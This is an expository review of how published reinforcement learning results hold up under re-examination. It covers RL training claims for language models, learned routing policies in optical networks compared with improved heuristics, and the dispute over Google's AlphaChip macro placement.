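Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested several surprising claims on different models and kinds of task. These included claims that one training example can be enough, that rewards need not be accurate, and that training only on wrong answers can work as well as more sophisticated methods. They measured how well each model already suited its task by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. A model with a 20 per cent chance of solving a question on each attempt has a pass@8 of about 83 per cent, so it is able to solve the question even though most of its answers are wrong.

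Many of the surprising results appeared only when pass@k was already high. On harder tasks, the models learned little from the unusual methods, but standard reinforcement learning still worked. So the disputes about random rewards and single examples concern particular claims, mostly about fairly small Qwen models on a few mathematics tests, and don't show that reinforcement learning fails to improve language models.

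Even a well-measured gain on such a test may be weak evidence of wider ability. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on a benchmark's training questions with models trained directly on its test questions. The scores were nearly the same, although training on the test questions ought to give an unfair advantage. This difference, which they call the Oracle Performance Gap, would also be small if a method had learned a general skill perfectly, so they added stress tests with shifted data, different difficulty levels and counterfactual versions of the questions. The same methods struggled on these tests. They conclude that current benchmarks can't reliably distinguish further progress.

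Researchers also sample answers to decide which questions are difficult, and some training methods treat those questions differently. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) re-examined another team's finding that models can't learn from certain hard questions even when they occasionally answer them correctly. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on 1,023 mathematics questions, using five seeds.

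A question gets the label if the model's measured success rate on it is at most 10 per cent. With eight attempts, every answer must be wrong, because one success makes the rate 12.5 per cent. A question with a true success rate of 15 per cent would still get the label 27 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 5 per cent would miss it 34 per cent of the time.

Combining results from several training runs didn't solve the problem. The original rule excluded any question that earned no reward in at least one run, since the finding concerned questions the model could sometimes answer. Applied to the five runs, this rule left 74 "unlearnable" questions. Excluding only the questions that earned no reward in any of the five runs left 228. With each added run, the original rule is more likely to exclude a hard question because of one unlucky run, so more data makes the set smaller without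 making it more accurate.

Chakma and colleagues tested one unchanged model twice, with 32 attempts per question. The two resulting sets of hard questions disagreed about 81 per cent as much as sets from separately trained models, so most of the disagreement did not come from training. Agreement here is the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either. It was only 0.63 to 0.73 with 8 to 16 attempts per question, and the researchers estimate that reaching 0.90 would take 242.

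The original finding partly held, since the supposedly unlearnable questions improved at only about a third of the rate of the learnable ones. The other team had found that training updates from different hard questions had less in common than those from easy ones, and suggested that the model represents the hard questions badly. But hard questions also supply fewer correct answers from which to estimate an update. When Chakma and colleagues used equal numbers of correct answers, the similarity among updates was 1.5 times as high for easy questions as for hard ones, down from 2.3 times. The remaining difference has no agreed explanation.

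## Recreating five papers' problems: routing in optical networks

Checking a group of published comparisons means dealing with the problem, code, tuning, measurement and chance all at once. In *Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Resource Allocation in Optical Networks*, Doherty, Matzner and colleagues (2025) did this for five influential papers on routing data through fibre-optic networks, each of which had reported that a learned policy beat the usual heuristics. They recreated the papers' problems in one simulator and improved a standard heuristic in two simple ways. The improved heuristic matched or beat the learned policies on almost every problem.

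### Finding a path and free slots

An optical network consists of nodes, such as cities, joined by fibre links. Engineers divide each fibre's spectrum, the range of light frequencies it carries, into narrow slots. Requests arrive at random times, each for a connection between two nodes at a certain data rate for a limited period. The program must immediately choose a path and a group of adjacent slots for each request. If it can't find a path with suitable slots, it blocks the request. The score is the blocking probability, the share of requests blocked, so lower is better.

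A connection has to use the same slots on every link of its path, the slots have to be adjacent, and the connection can't move once it is running. These rules can block a request even when enough slots are free. For example, if a link has five slots and two connections occupy slots 2 and 4, a request for two slots fails because no two of the three free slots are adjacent.

The length of the path affects how many slots a request needs, because a signal that travels a shorter distance can carry more data in each slot. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *DeepRMSA*, calculate the number as

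n = ⌈b / (m·C)⌉

Here b is the data rate, C is the rate one slot carries in the simplest signal format, and the brackets mean rounding up. The multiplier m depends on the length of the path. In the recreated problems it is 4 for paths of up to 625 km, 3 up to 1,250 km, 2 up to 2,500 km and 1 up to 10,000 km. If C is 12.5 gigabits per second, a request for 100 gigabits per second takes two slots on a path of up to 625 km and eight on a path longer than 2,500 km.

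The most common heuristic is K-shortest-paths first-fit (KSP-FF). It lists the K shortest paths between the two nodes, tries them in order, and takes the first free block of slots on the first path that has one. A variant, FF-KSP, takes the lowest-numbered free block across all K paths. Neither heuristic involves learning, and the user only has to choose K and how to sort the paths.

DeepRMSA was the first learned policy to beat KSP-FF. Its neural network receives the request and a summary of the free slots on five paths, and picks one of the paths. The program then assigns the request the first free block on that path, as KSP-FF would. The reward is 1 for a served request and −1 for a blocked one. Chen and colleagues reported 20.3 per cent less blocking than KSP-FF on NSFNET, a 14-node network, and 14.3 per cent less on COST239, which has 11 nodes.

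### From 97 papers to five

Doherty and colleagues first surveyed 97 peer-reviewed papers that apply reinforcement learning to allocating resources in optical networks. Most of the papers that compared their policy with KSP-FF, or with another heuristic that considers several paths, reported 20 to 30 per cent less blocking. The team then chose five highly cited papers that used DeepRMSA as a baseline and had similar networks and traffic.

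| Paper | What the policy does | Reported blocking, compared with heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRMSA | Picks one of five paths | 20% lower |
| Reward-RMSA | The same, with a reward that reflects how scattered the free slots are | 32% lower |
| GCN-RMSA | The same, with a neural network designed for graphs | Up to 30% lower |
| MaskRSA | Picks the path and the slots | Less than a tenth |
| PtrNet-RSA | Builds the path node by node and picks the slots | Less than a tenth |

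Five papers chosen in this way can't show what share of the 97 would fail the same test. But the team considered them the field's best examples of benchmarking, so the others probably didn't use stronger baselines on the whole.

The network names were not enough to recreate the problems. GCN-RMSA and PtrNet-RSA both use a network called USNET, but with different links. PtrNet-RSA has its own variant of COST239, and *Heuristic Evaluation*, in the documentation for the team's simulator, XLRON, lists a "published" and a "real" version of that variant. In MaskRSA and PtrNet-RSA, traffic in both directions shares one fibre, while the other three papers have a fibre for each direction and therefore more capacity. Each fibre has 40, 80 or 100 slots, depending on the paper. PtrNet-RSA ignores distance, so a request needs the same number of slots on any path.

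Doherty and colleagues matched all of this, along with how often requests arrive, how long they last and how much data they carry. They wrote to the papers' authors to settle details that the descriptions left unclear.

### A hidden detail in the traffic

DeepRMSA, Reward-RMSA and GCN-RMSA share a codebase that draws each connection's holding time (how long it lasts) from an exponential distribution with mean m and redraws any value above 2m. The published papers don't make this explicit. Chen and colleagues describe requests that arrive in a Poisson process with a given average duration, which a reader would naturally take to mean ordinary exponential holding times.

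Redrawing the long times lowers the average. In an exponential distribution, a share e⁻² of the draws, about 13.5 per cent, is above 2m. The distribution has no memory, so a connection that has already lasted 2m will last another m on average, and these long draws have a mean of 3m. Let x be the mean of the draws that the program keeps. The overall mean, m, is a weighted average of the two groups:

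m = (1 − e⁻²)·x + e⁻²·3m

Solving for x gives

x = m·(1 − 3e⁻²) / (1 − e⁻²) = m·(1 − 2e⁻² / (1 − e⁻²)) ≈ 0.687m

Doherty and colleagues found the same reduction of about 31 per cent by drawing a million holding times with and without the rule.

Traffic load, measured in erlangs, is the arrival rate multiplied by the mean holding time. It equals the average number of connections that would be running if the network never blocked any. With the shorter holding times, a stated load of 250 erlangs is really about 172, and 600 is about 412, so the three papers tested their policies with about 31 per cent less traffic than they stated.

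This doesn't bias comparisons within one of these papers, provided that all its methods ran in the same code, but it makes the scores unsafe to copy. At a stated load of 168 erlangs on NSFNET, the true load is about 115, and KSP-FF with K = 5 blocks about 1 per cent of requests. A researcher who rebuilt the problem from the paper, without the redrawing, would get a true load of 168. The original code reaches that level at a stated load of about 245, where the same heuristic blocks nearly 5 per cent. The rebuilt heuristic would therefore appear to block about five times as many requests as the published one. This estimate assumes that blocking depends mainly on the average load. The redrawing also removes the longest connections, which may have a further effect.

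### The calibration run

To check their work, Doherty and colleagues ran KSP-FF in each recreated problem with the original papers' settings (K = 5, with paths sorted by length in kilometres). KSP-FF suits this check because it needs no training and behaves the same way on the same traffic, so a large mismatch would point to an error in the recreated problem, the measurement or the code.

They ran ten simulations at each load, each with 3,000 requests to fill the network followed by 10,000 that counted. They checked that the published score was within two standard deviations of their average. For DeepRMSA on NSFNET, the published heuristic blocked 5.10 per cent of requests and the recreated one 5.00 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.29. On COST239, the figures were 6.75 and 6.69 per cent.

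The calibration run can also expose mistakes in a paper. The DeepRMSA preprint gives, for NSFNET, an arrival rate of 10 and a duration of 15, or 150 erlangs, but the reproduction uses 250. At 154 erlangs, the recreated heuristic blocked 0.69 per cent of requests, far below the published 5.10, so the true setting can't have been 150. A duration of 25 would give 250 erlangs, so "15" may be a misprint.

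Doherty and colleagues call the agreement excellent in all cases, which is slightly too generous. Their appendix compares 71 combinations of paper, network and load, and eight fail the two-deviation test. Three of the failures are isolated and could easily be chance, since about one in 20 correct matches should fail. The other five cover every load tested for PtrNet-RSA on COST239 with 40 slots. At the lightest load, the published heuristic blocked 2.50 per cent and the recreated one 3.36, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The recreated problem evidently differs from the original in some way, but it is harder, so the error works against the heuristic that the team was about to test.

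A calibration run can miss a difference that doesn't affect the chosen baseline, such as an error in the inputs to a neural network. Two errors may also cancel out, though this is unlikely to happen at several loads and on several optical networks.

### A better heuristic

The first improvement was to sort the paths by their number of links, using kilometres only to break ties. Suppose one path covers 1,200 km over four links and another covers 1,240 km over two. With the formula above, a request for 100 gigabits per second needs three slots on each link of either path. The first path therefore uses 12 slots and the second only six, yet sorting by distance puts the first path ahead. In a 1998 thesis on optical networks, Stefano Baroni had already noticed the advantage of counting links.

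The second improvement was to raise K from 5 to 50. Doherty and colleagues had tested six heuristics with different values of K, using 3,000 simulations of 10,000 requests for each result. Blocking fell as K rose, with no significant gain beyond 50. KSP-FF was among the best on the smaller networks, and FF-KSP was best on the larger ones. They chose these settings on the same networks they used for the final comparison. This would normally be a concern, but a lucky choice can't explain much here because they used the same K and sorting rule for all five papers and based each result on 30 million requests.

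The table shows some of the results, as percentages of requests blocked. The last three columns come from the recreated problems.

| Problem and stated load | Learned policy, published | K = 5, by km, published | K = 5, by km | K = 5, by links | K = 50, by links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRMSA, NSFNET, 250 | 4.00 | 5.10 | 5.00 | 2.93 | 2.33 |
| GCN-RMSA, USNET, 400 | 2.20 | 2.70 | 2.79 | 1.53 | 0.23 |
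| MaskRSA, NSFNET, 160 | 5.30 | 6.00 | 6.37 | 4.65 | 4.15 |
| MaskRSA, JPN48, 160 | 1.60 | 5.00 | 5.40 | 2.00 | 0.18 |
| PtrNet-RSA, COST239, 40 slots, 420 | 0.39 | 5.50 | 6.24 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| PtrNet-RSA, USNET, 80 slots, 280 | 0.15 | 1.40 | 1.78 | 0.87 | 0.38 |

On NSFNET, sorting paths by number of links was enough for the heuristic to beat every learned policy, even with K = 5. On larger networks, such as the 48-node JPN48, it often needed more paths as well. With both changes, the heuristic matched or beat the learned policies in every case except PtrNet-RSA on USNET with 80 slots. In just over half of the 71 comparisons, it blocked at most about a tenth as many requests as the learned policy.

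A network operator would see a smaller improvement than these ratios suggest. On JPN48 at 130 erlangs, the learned policy blocked 0.20 per cent of requests and the heuristic 0.02 per cent, a tenfold difference. But the heuristic's blocking reached 0.18 per cent at 160 erlangs, so the heuristic carried about 23 per cent more traffic at roughly equal blocking. The lowest blocking rates are also imprecise, because at 0.02 per cent, ten simulations of 10,000 requests contain about 20 blocked requests, fewer than the minimum of 100 that Doherty and colleagues themselves suggest.

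### The one exception

For PtrNet-RSA on USNET with 80 slots, the learned policy blocked fewer requests than the improved heuristic at six of the eight loads. Doherty and colleagues say the published results were within one standard deviation of the heuristic's average and might therefore be spurious, but at two loads the gap was larger than that. The policy blocked 0.15 per cent of requests at 280 erlangs, against the heuristic's 0.38 per cent (standard deviation 0.13), and 0.29 per cent at 290 erlangs, against 0.54 per cent (standard deviation 0.15). Chance could produce either gap, but is a less likely explanation for six leads in a row.

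The calibration results suggest another explanation, that the recreated problem is slightly harder than the published one. On this problem, the recreated K = 5 heuristic blocked 12 to 27 per cent more requests than the published one at every load. Each difference passes the two-deviation test, but all eight are in the same direction. The recreated heuristic's blocking at 270 erlangs (1.48 per cent) is close to the published figure for 280 (1.40 per cent), and the other loads show a similar shift of about 10 erlangs.

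Comparing the learned policy at each load with the improved heuristic at a load 10 erlangs lower removes most of the policy's lead. The policy's 0.15, 0.29 and 0.52 per cent then compare with the heuristic's 0.16, 0.38 and 0.54, and the heuristic does better at the three heaviest loads. This adjustment is rough, because a harder problem may not affect both methods equally. Still, the exception now looks more like a tie than a clear win for learning.

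### Learned scores copied from papers

Doherty and colleagues reran only the heuristics. They took the learned policies' scores from the papers' text or read them off charts, and none of these scores came with an error bar. They chose not to retrain the policies because the papers gave too little detail and because training is sensitive to hyperparameters and seeds. A badly retrained policy would also have been an unfair opponent. (Whether authors should always rerun learned baselines is a wider question.)

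The comparison therefore relies on copied numbers, but it is much safer than copying a score unchecked, because the calibration run tests whether the problem and the measurement match. Most of the heuristic's leads are also too large to be explained by small mismatches or chart-reading errors. The comparison can't show how the learned policies would have done with better training, or with 50 paths to choose from instead of the five DeepRMSA had. The fairest comparison on the number of paths is with the heuristic that also had five but sorted them by number of links, and that heuristic still won on NSFNET.

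All the comparisons measure only blocking. PtrNet-RSA's reward also included signal quality, so the comparisons test only part of what that policy learned to do. Operators also care about delay and equipment costs, and a heuristic that reduces blocking by using longer routes may do worse on those.

Rerunning heuristics takes little computation compared with retraining. XLRON's *Reproducing the Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to the released scripts, puts the whole set of experiments at a few hours on one A100 graphics processor.

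### Estimating the room for improvement

Beating the learned policies doesn't show that the heuristic is close to the best possible method. For problems this large, nobody can calculate the best possible blocking, but it is possible to estimate a limit by making the problem easier. Let X be the set of allocations that obey all the rules, and Y the larger set that remains after dropping one rule. If B(x) is the blocking under allocation x, then

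min B(x) over Y ≤ min B(x) over X

because every allocation in X is also in Y. The best score on the easier, "relaxed" problem is therefore a lower bound on blocking in the original one.

Doherty and colleagues dropped the rule that running connections can't move. Their simulation uses the best heuristic until that heuristic can't fit a new request. It then removes all the connections, sorts them and the new request by the amount of spectrum they need, and puts them back into the empty network, largest first. If everything fits, it accepts the request. On the link with five slots and connections in slots 2 and 4, moving the connection in slot 4 to slot 1 would free slots 3 to 5, enough for a request that needs two. The rule is an operating practice rather than a physical limit, and Meta has rearranged connections in its own working network to free spectrum.

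When both methods blocked 0.1 per cent of requests, the relaxed method carried 19 to 36 per cent more traffic than the heuristic on most of the problems. The gain was only 1 to 8 per cent in the version of PtrNet-RSA with 40 slots, where each request needs just one slot, so free slots don't have to be adjacent to be useful.

These figures are estimates of the bound, because the simulation doesn't find the best solution to the relaxed problem. It repacks the connections with a heuristic, which may fail to fit them in even when a better arrangement would. It also accepts every request it can fit, although refusing one demanding request might leave room for several smaller ones later. A method that can't move connections may never get near the relaxed score, so the gap doesn't measure how much a better policy could gain.

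XLRON's *Capacity Bound Estimation* describes a second approach, which looks for bottlenecks by dividing the nodes into two groups, finding the links that join them, and checking whether those links have enough free slots for the traffic that must cross. Because it considers only the most congested divisions, it ignores the need to use the same slots along a whole path. Kenji Cruzado and colleagues had used a method of this kind on other problems and estimated gaps of 5 to 16 per cent.

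### Learned policies that do better

The same group has also trained its own policies. Doherty and Beghelli (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Graph Attention for Routing and Wavelength Assignment*, studied networks with a fixed grid of wavelengths, in which a new service can share an existing connection with spare capacity. After 200 million training steps, their policy carried 8.5 terabits per second more than a heuristic with K = 5. The gain is given as 1.2 per cent in the abstract and 1.8 per cent in the body. The heuristic accepted 7,094 services and the policy accepted about 85 more, which agrees with the abstract's figure.

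Even this small lead depends on K. In Doherty and Beghelli's own results, the heuristic accepted 7,190 services with K = 2, about the same as the learned policy's 7,179. The heuristic had done better with more paths on the five papers' problems, but here it did better with fewer, so a good setting for one problem may be a poor one for another.

In May 2026, Doherty, Beghelli and Toni reported a stronger result in *Graph Transformers and Stabilized Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Dynamic Routing*. They returned to the five papers' problems with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained it with PPO for 32 to 100 million steps per problem, which took between 37 minutes and 1 hour 40 minutes on one graphics processor. It matched or beat the best heuristic on every problem, though on several the two curves almost coincide. The largest gain was 13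 per cent more traffic, on PtrNet-RSA's version of USNET with 80 slots, the one problem on which an earlier policy had appeared to beat the heuristic.

On COST239 with 40 slots, the transformer blocked fewer requests than the relaxed method, even though the transformer couldn't move any connections. This would be impossible if the relaxed method gave a true bound, so the result confirms that the 2025 figures are only estimates. Doherty and colleagues now suggest that other methods might carry up to 20 per cent more traffic than the heuristic in the most extreme case, compared with the earlier figure of 36 per cent.

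The researchers adjusted several of the transformer's hyperparameters for each problem but kept K = 50 for the heuristics. On NSFNET with DeepRMSA's settings, the transformer slightly beat the heuristic only after they restricted it to choosing paths, and on JPN48 only after a second round of training. The small leads on these two problems are therefore weak evidence that the transformer is better. The 13 per cent lead is harder to attribute to tuning, since raising K beyond 50 had improved the heuristic little. The error bars show variation between simulations, not between training runs.

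They also tested two larger networks, USA100 with 100 nodes and TataInd with 143. This time they tuned the heuristic for each network, trying values of K from 10 to 100, and chose FF-KSP with K = 70 for USA100 and K = 90 for TataInd. At 0.1 per cent blocking, the transformer carried about 4 per cent more traffic than the tuned heuristic on USA100 and about 3 per cent more on TataInd. On USA100, its routes were about 200 km shorter on average, and it spread connections more evenly over the spectrum.

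The choice of heuristic again had a large effect on how good the learned policy looked. At the load used for training on USA100, KSP-FF blocked 3.53 per cent of requests and FF-KSP blocked 0.72 per cent, with the same 70 paths. If the researchers had used only KSP-FF as a baseline, they could have reported that the transformer reduced blocking by about four-fifths or more, but most of that reduction would have come from comparing it with the weaker heuristic.

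## When a reproduction is itself disputed: chip placement

A group of critics retrained a famous learned method for chip design, a step Doherty and colleagues did not take with the learned policies for optical networks. The critics found that the method mostly did worse than an older one. The learned method's inventors replied that the critics had not run it properly.

Their argument is about fidelity, the degree to which a reproduction runs the method its authors intended. A reproduction may fail because the method is weak or because the copy is unfaithful. Suppose any copy of a weak method fails 90 per cent of the time, while a faithful copy of a good method fails 10 per cent of the time. A faithful copy is then nine times as likely to fail if the method is weak as if it is good. If unfaithful copies of a good method fail 60 per cent of the time, the ratio for an unfaithful copy is only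 1.5, and its failure is only slight evidence against the method.

### Placing macros on a chip

A block of a computer chip contains macros, which are large components such as memories, and standard cells, which are small logic gates and can number in the millions. Macro placement means choosing positions for the macros so that the cells and wires fit around them and the finished block is fast and uses little power. Engineers judge a layout by running commercial design software on it, which takes up to 72 hours.

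That is far too slow for reinforcement learning, which needs hundreds of thousands of practice layouts. In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020) therefore trained their agent on a proxy cost, a rough estimate meant to take only milliseconds. Here again, the training reward differs from the final metric. The proxy's main component is wirelength. For each set of points that a wire must join, the program adds the width and height of the smallest rectangle around them. Points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 5) give 3 + 5 = 8.

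The agent places macros one at a time, largest first, on a coarse grid. A simpler procedure then positions clusters of standard cells as if springs pulled connected ones together. Every reward is zero until this is finished, when the agent receives

R = −wirelength − λ · congestion − γ · density

Congestion estimates how crowded the wires are, and density how crowded the components are. In the version of *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* published in *Nature*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) set λ and γ to 0.01. They pre-trained the agent for 48 hours on 20 blocks, mostly from Google's AI chips (TPUs), then trained it further on each new block for up to six hours. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

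They compared it with three baselines. Simulated annealing makes small random changes to a layout, such as swapping two macros. It keeps improvements and sometimes accepts a worse layout, but less often as the run goes on. RePlAce, an academic program, treats components as electric charges that repel one another and moves them all at once. The third baseline was human experts using commercial software.

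AlphaChip did best on each of five TPU blocks on worst negative slack, the time by which the slowest signal misses its deadline. It beat the human experts on only two blocks on total negative slack, which adds up the missed time across all signals. RePlAce had the shortest wires on three blocks. The paper gives no such measurements for simulated annealing.

### The first assessment and Google's reply

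Google released code for the method in January 2022, but it provided the procedure that positions the standard cells and the calculation of the proxy cost only as compiled programs, and it left out the annealing baseline. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, worked out how the two compiled parts behaved and wrote open versions of them. They also found differences between Google's paper and the code. The code's default weights for congestion and density were 0.5 and 1, not the 0.01 given in Google's paper, and Google engineers advised them to use 0.5 for both.

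For annealing, they followed *Stronger Baselines*, an unpublished 2022 study by another group at Google, which had added new kinds of move and better starting layouts. They ran 320 copies of the annealer for 12.5 hours and kept the best result. They tested three open circuit designs, Ariane (133 macros), BlackParrot (220) and MemPool (324), each in an older 45-nanometre technology and a 12-nanometre one.

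Annealing had a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip on four of the six circuits and shorter wires on five, while AlphaChip had less total negative slack on four. On 17 older public circuits, annealing had a lower proxy cost every time and shorter estimated wires on 16.

*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) replies that the critics tested "a different and inferior approach". The critics had not pre-trained the agent, which the paper compares to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game. The paper also objects to the amount of computation, the length of training, the choice of circuits and the rewritten code. It says that even this weakened version beat RePlAce. The agent had a lower proxy cost on the four modern circuits that RePlAce could handle, but RePlAce had shorter wires on three of those, and both a lower proxy cost and shorter wires on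 all 17 older circuits.

*Nature* investigated the paper and reviewed it a second time. In September 2024 it published an addendum by the original team instead of a correction. Goldie and colleagues say an editor had told them that little needed correcting. The addendum reported results on one more private TPU block. Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, objects that one undisclosed block can't support a general conclusion. The journal's decision counts in the paper's favour, but the comparison with a stronger annealer is still missing.

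Markov's case rests on the agreement between the 2023 assessment and *Stronger Baselines*. But Markov co-wrote *Stronger Baselines*, as Goldie and colleagues point out, so the two studies are less independent of him than they look. They add that a committee at Google found the conclusions of *Stronger Baselines* unsupported, and that simple scripts made AlphaChip do much better than the study had reported. Kahng co-wrote RePlAce, one of the baselines that AlphaChip reportedly beat. Because people on every side have a stake in the result, experiments that others can rerun are better evidence than anyone's verdict.

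### A second attempt

The critics then repeated their work with most of the objections in mind. A journal accepted the resulting paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025.

| | *Nature* paper | 2023 assessment | Updated assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 blocks, 48 hours | None | Google's released weights, from 20 TPU blocks |
| Programs collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
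| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Training on each circuit | Up to 6 hours | 200 iterations | Usually 400 iterations |
| Newest technology | 7 nm or smaller | 12 nm | 7 nm |

The critics also improved the annealer, which now runs 80 copies and, at nine points in the run, replaces all of them with duplicates of the best eight. On MemPool at 45 nanometres, this lowered its proxy cost from 1.489 to 1.175. They left AlphaChip mostly at its default settings, so they put more effort into improving the baseline than the method under test, the reverse of the usual bias in tuning. Several outside researchers have since replicated the annealing results.

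The table shows some of the new scores, with the proxy cost first and the length of the finished wires second. Lower is better for both.

| Circuit | AlphaChip, no pre-training | AlphaChip, Google's weights | Annealing | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 7 nm | 0.965; 1.03 m | 0.950; 1.01 m | 0.928; 0.89 m | 1.461; 1.18 m |
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | 1.044; 11.4 m | 0.908; 8.9 m | 0.808; 7.3 m | 1.186; 6.5 m |
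| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 1.057; 47.8 m | 0.970; 33.2 m | 0.878; 28.9 m | 1.263; 25.9 m |
| MemPool, 45 nm | 1.280; 119.6 m | 1.108; 112.5 m | 1.175; 115.2 m | 1.715; 107.6 m |

Annealing had a lower proxy cost than the pre-trained AlphaChip on six of nine circuits and shorter wires on seven. AlphaChip had less total negative slack on more than half of the nine circuits.

### Pre-training

Before Google released its weights, both sides could cite Google's documents. The *Nature* paper showed that pre-training saved more than 30 hours of training on Ariane. But according to the instructions that came with the code, training from scratch on Ariane matched or beat the paper's results. Markov also cites a follow-up by Google researchers in which pre-training on varied blocks saved time without improving the final layouts.

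The new scores show that the benefit of pre-training depends on the circuit. On BlackParrot and MemPool, Google's pre-trained weights lowered the proxy cost by 8 to 15 per cent wherever both versions finished training, and on BlackParrot at 45 nanometres they shortened the wires by 31 per cent. They made no clear difference on Ariane at 7 nanometres, where nine runs from scratch averaged 0.949 and the single pre-trained run scored 0.950. Google was therefore right that the 2023 assessment had understated AlphaChip on large circuits. However, pre-training closes only part of the gap, and annealing still does better on BlackParrot.

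Markov warns that Google released AlphaChip's weights without the training data, so the model may have been pre-trained on some of the test circuits. Such overlap would have helped AlphaChip, so it can't explain why annealing won.

A more serious limitation is that the test circuits weren't TPU blocks. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says AlphaChip practises on blocks from earlier TPU generations before designing the current one, and The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that Google's researchers advise outsiders to pre-train on their own blocks. Cheng and colleagues pre-trained on flipped and shifted copies of the circuit they were about to test. The result on Ariane was worse than with Google's weights, and on MemPool the runs using the three largest sets of copies never converged. But seven variants of one circuit are a poor substitute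 for 20 different blocks. An appendix to the updated assessment says that no gap remains on pre-training, while the assessment's abstract more accurately lists the pre-training method among the open questions.

### Computation and convergence

Goldie and colleagues support their complaint about computation with an experiment in which more graphics processors gave faster and better training. But the experiment used at most eight, the same number the critics used, so it doesn't show that 16 would be better. According to Cheng and colleagues, the paper that reported the experiment recommends eight processors and describes extra collecting programs as a way to save time.

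The critics compensated for their slower hardware by training longer. With Google's weights, training took between 36 and 189 hours per circuit, compared with six hours or less in the *Nature* paper. On BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, AlphaChip used about 24 times as much computation as annealing, counting one GPU as ten CPUs, so it probably did not lose for lack of computation. These runs do not test Google's claim about speed, because a six-hour limit would be unfair on slower hardware.

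Whether the training runs converged is harder to settle. Goldie and colleagues examined the four training curves available from the 2023 assessment and found that none had levelled off. The critics replied that they had followed Google's instructions, and that longer training made some final measurements better and others worse. In the updated assessment, they allowed up to 400 iterations, twice the number Google suggests.

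The 400 iterations amount to half as much practice as in 2023, despite being twice as many, because Google had changed the code in the meantime. By default, an iteration now contains 256 practice layouts instead of 1,024, so the total fell from 204,800 to 102,400. Google says the smaller iterations help training to converge, so the change may do no harm. Still, the number of iterations doesn't show that the agent had learned all it could.

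Training can also converge in one run and fail to converge in another with the same computer, circuit and seed, so the critics tried again before recording a failure. For Ariane at 7 nanometres, they ran AlphaChip from scratch nine times and annealing ten times. Annealing's average proxy cost was about five standard errors lower, and its wires were 11 per cent shorter.

They did no such repeats with Google's weights, so these runs don't fully support their claim of "statistically significant differences" from the latest AlphaChip. On Ariane at 12 nanometres, annealing scored 0.692 and the pre-trained AlphaChip scored 0.695, and another run could easily reverse the order. Annealing's lead of 9 to 17 per cent on the three BlackParrot circuits is much harder to attribute to chance.

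### Test circuits and rewritten code

Google objected that 45- and 12-nanometre circuits differ physically from modern ones, in which wires become congested at lower densities. It also argued that the critics should have adjusted the weights in the proxy cost. Markov replied that estimated wirelength scales with the size of a chip, so wirelength is a valid test in any technology. His reply answers the objection for wirelength but not for congestion or density.

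The updated assessment answers it better by including Google's public version of Ariane, a 7-nanometre circuit, which also lets the critics check their AlphaChip runs against Google's results. Google's best published proxy cost for this circuit works out at 0.787, and the critics got 0.772 when training from scratch and 0.761 with Google's pre-trained weights. These results are the best evidence that they were running AlphaChip correctly, at least on a circuit of this size. Annealing scored 0.750, and its estimated wire length was 14 per cent shorter than that of the pre-trained AlphaChip.

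Cheng and colleagues then joined four copies of the circuit to make one with 532 macros, because the *Nature* addendum says that AlphaChip has worked in production on blocks with more than 500. AlphaChip failed to converge when trained from scratch. With Google's weights, it reached 0.707, against 0.693 for annealing. But all the macros in this circuit are the same size, unlike those in many real blocks, and Google's file lacks the information needed to measure timing.

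Google also complained that it couldn't check the 2023 results because the critics had not supplied the processed circuits despite more than ten requests. The critics now concede that nobody can regenerate the grouped circuits from 2023, because the program that groups the standard cells gives a different result each time it runs. They have since published their data and a version of the grouping step with a fixed seed, although the 12-nanometre technology remains private.

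The objection to rewritten code is weaker. The critics ran AlphaChip with Google's program and used their rewritten parts inside the annealer. Google's program also calculated the final proxy costs for both methods. A mistake in the rewritten parts would therefore have worsened the annealer's results, not AlphaChip's.

### Starting positions

Before grouping the standard cells, Google's code reads in component positions from commercial software, a step that the *Nature* paper doesn't mention. In 2023 the critics replaced these positions by stacking every component at one point. AlphaChip's wires were 7 to 10 per cent shorter with the software's positions than with the stacked ones. Markov treats this as evidence that AlphaChip depended on undisclosed help.

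Goldie and colleagues answered that stacking everything at one point produces useless groups, and that a fair test would skip the step. When they skipped it on a TPU block, wirelength hardly changed (5,176 with the starting positions and 5,133 without). The critics' newer experiment, on Ariane at 7 nanometres, also supports Google, because AlphaChip's wires were 5 per cent shorter with no starting positions. The paper should have described the step, but the step doesn't seem to explain AlphaChip's results.

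### The proxy and the finished chip

A lower proxy cost is useful only if it leads to a better chip. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues took 15 of AlphaChip's layouts and found that proxy cost predicted the final measurements poorly. Google objected that Cheng's team had kept only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9, which excluded most of the team's own results. Looking only at good layouts does weaken a correlation, so the proxy may still separate good layouts from terrible ones.

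The updated assessment uses 30 layouts with proxy costs below 1.0. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.40 between proxy cost and wirelength and 0.09 between proxy cost and total negative slack. If there are no ties, a correlation of τ means that two random layouts are in the same order on both measures with probability (1 + τ)/2. The layout with the lower proxy cost therefore has shorter wires about 70 per cent of the time, but less total negative slack only about 55 per cent of the time.

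This weakens the critics' case for annealing as well as AlphaChip's claims. Annealing's lower proxy cost doesn't prove that it makes better chips, and its timing results are mixed. On BlackParrot, the human experts' placements had the highest proxy costs in the table but the shortest wires.

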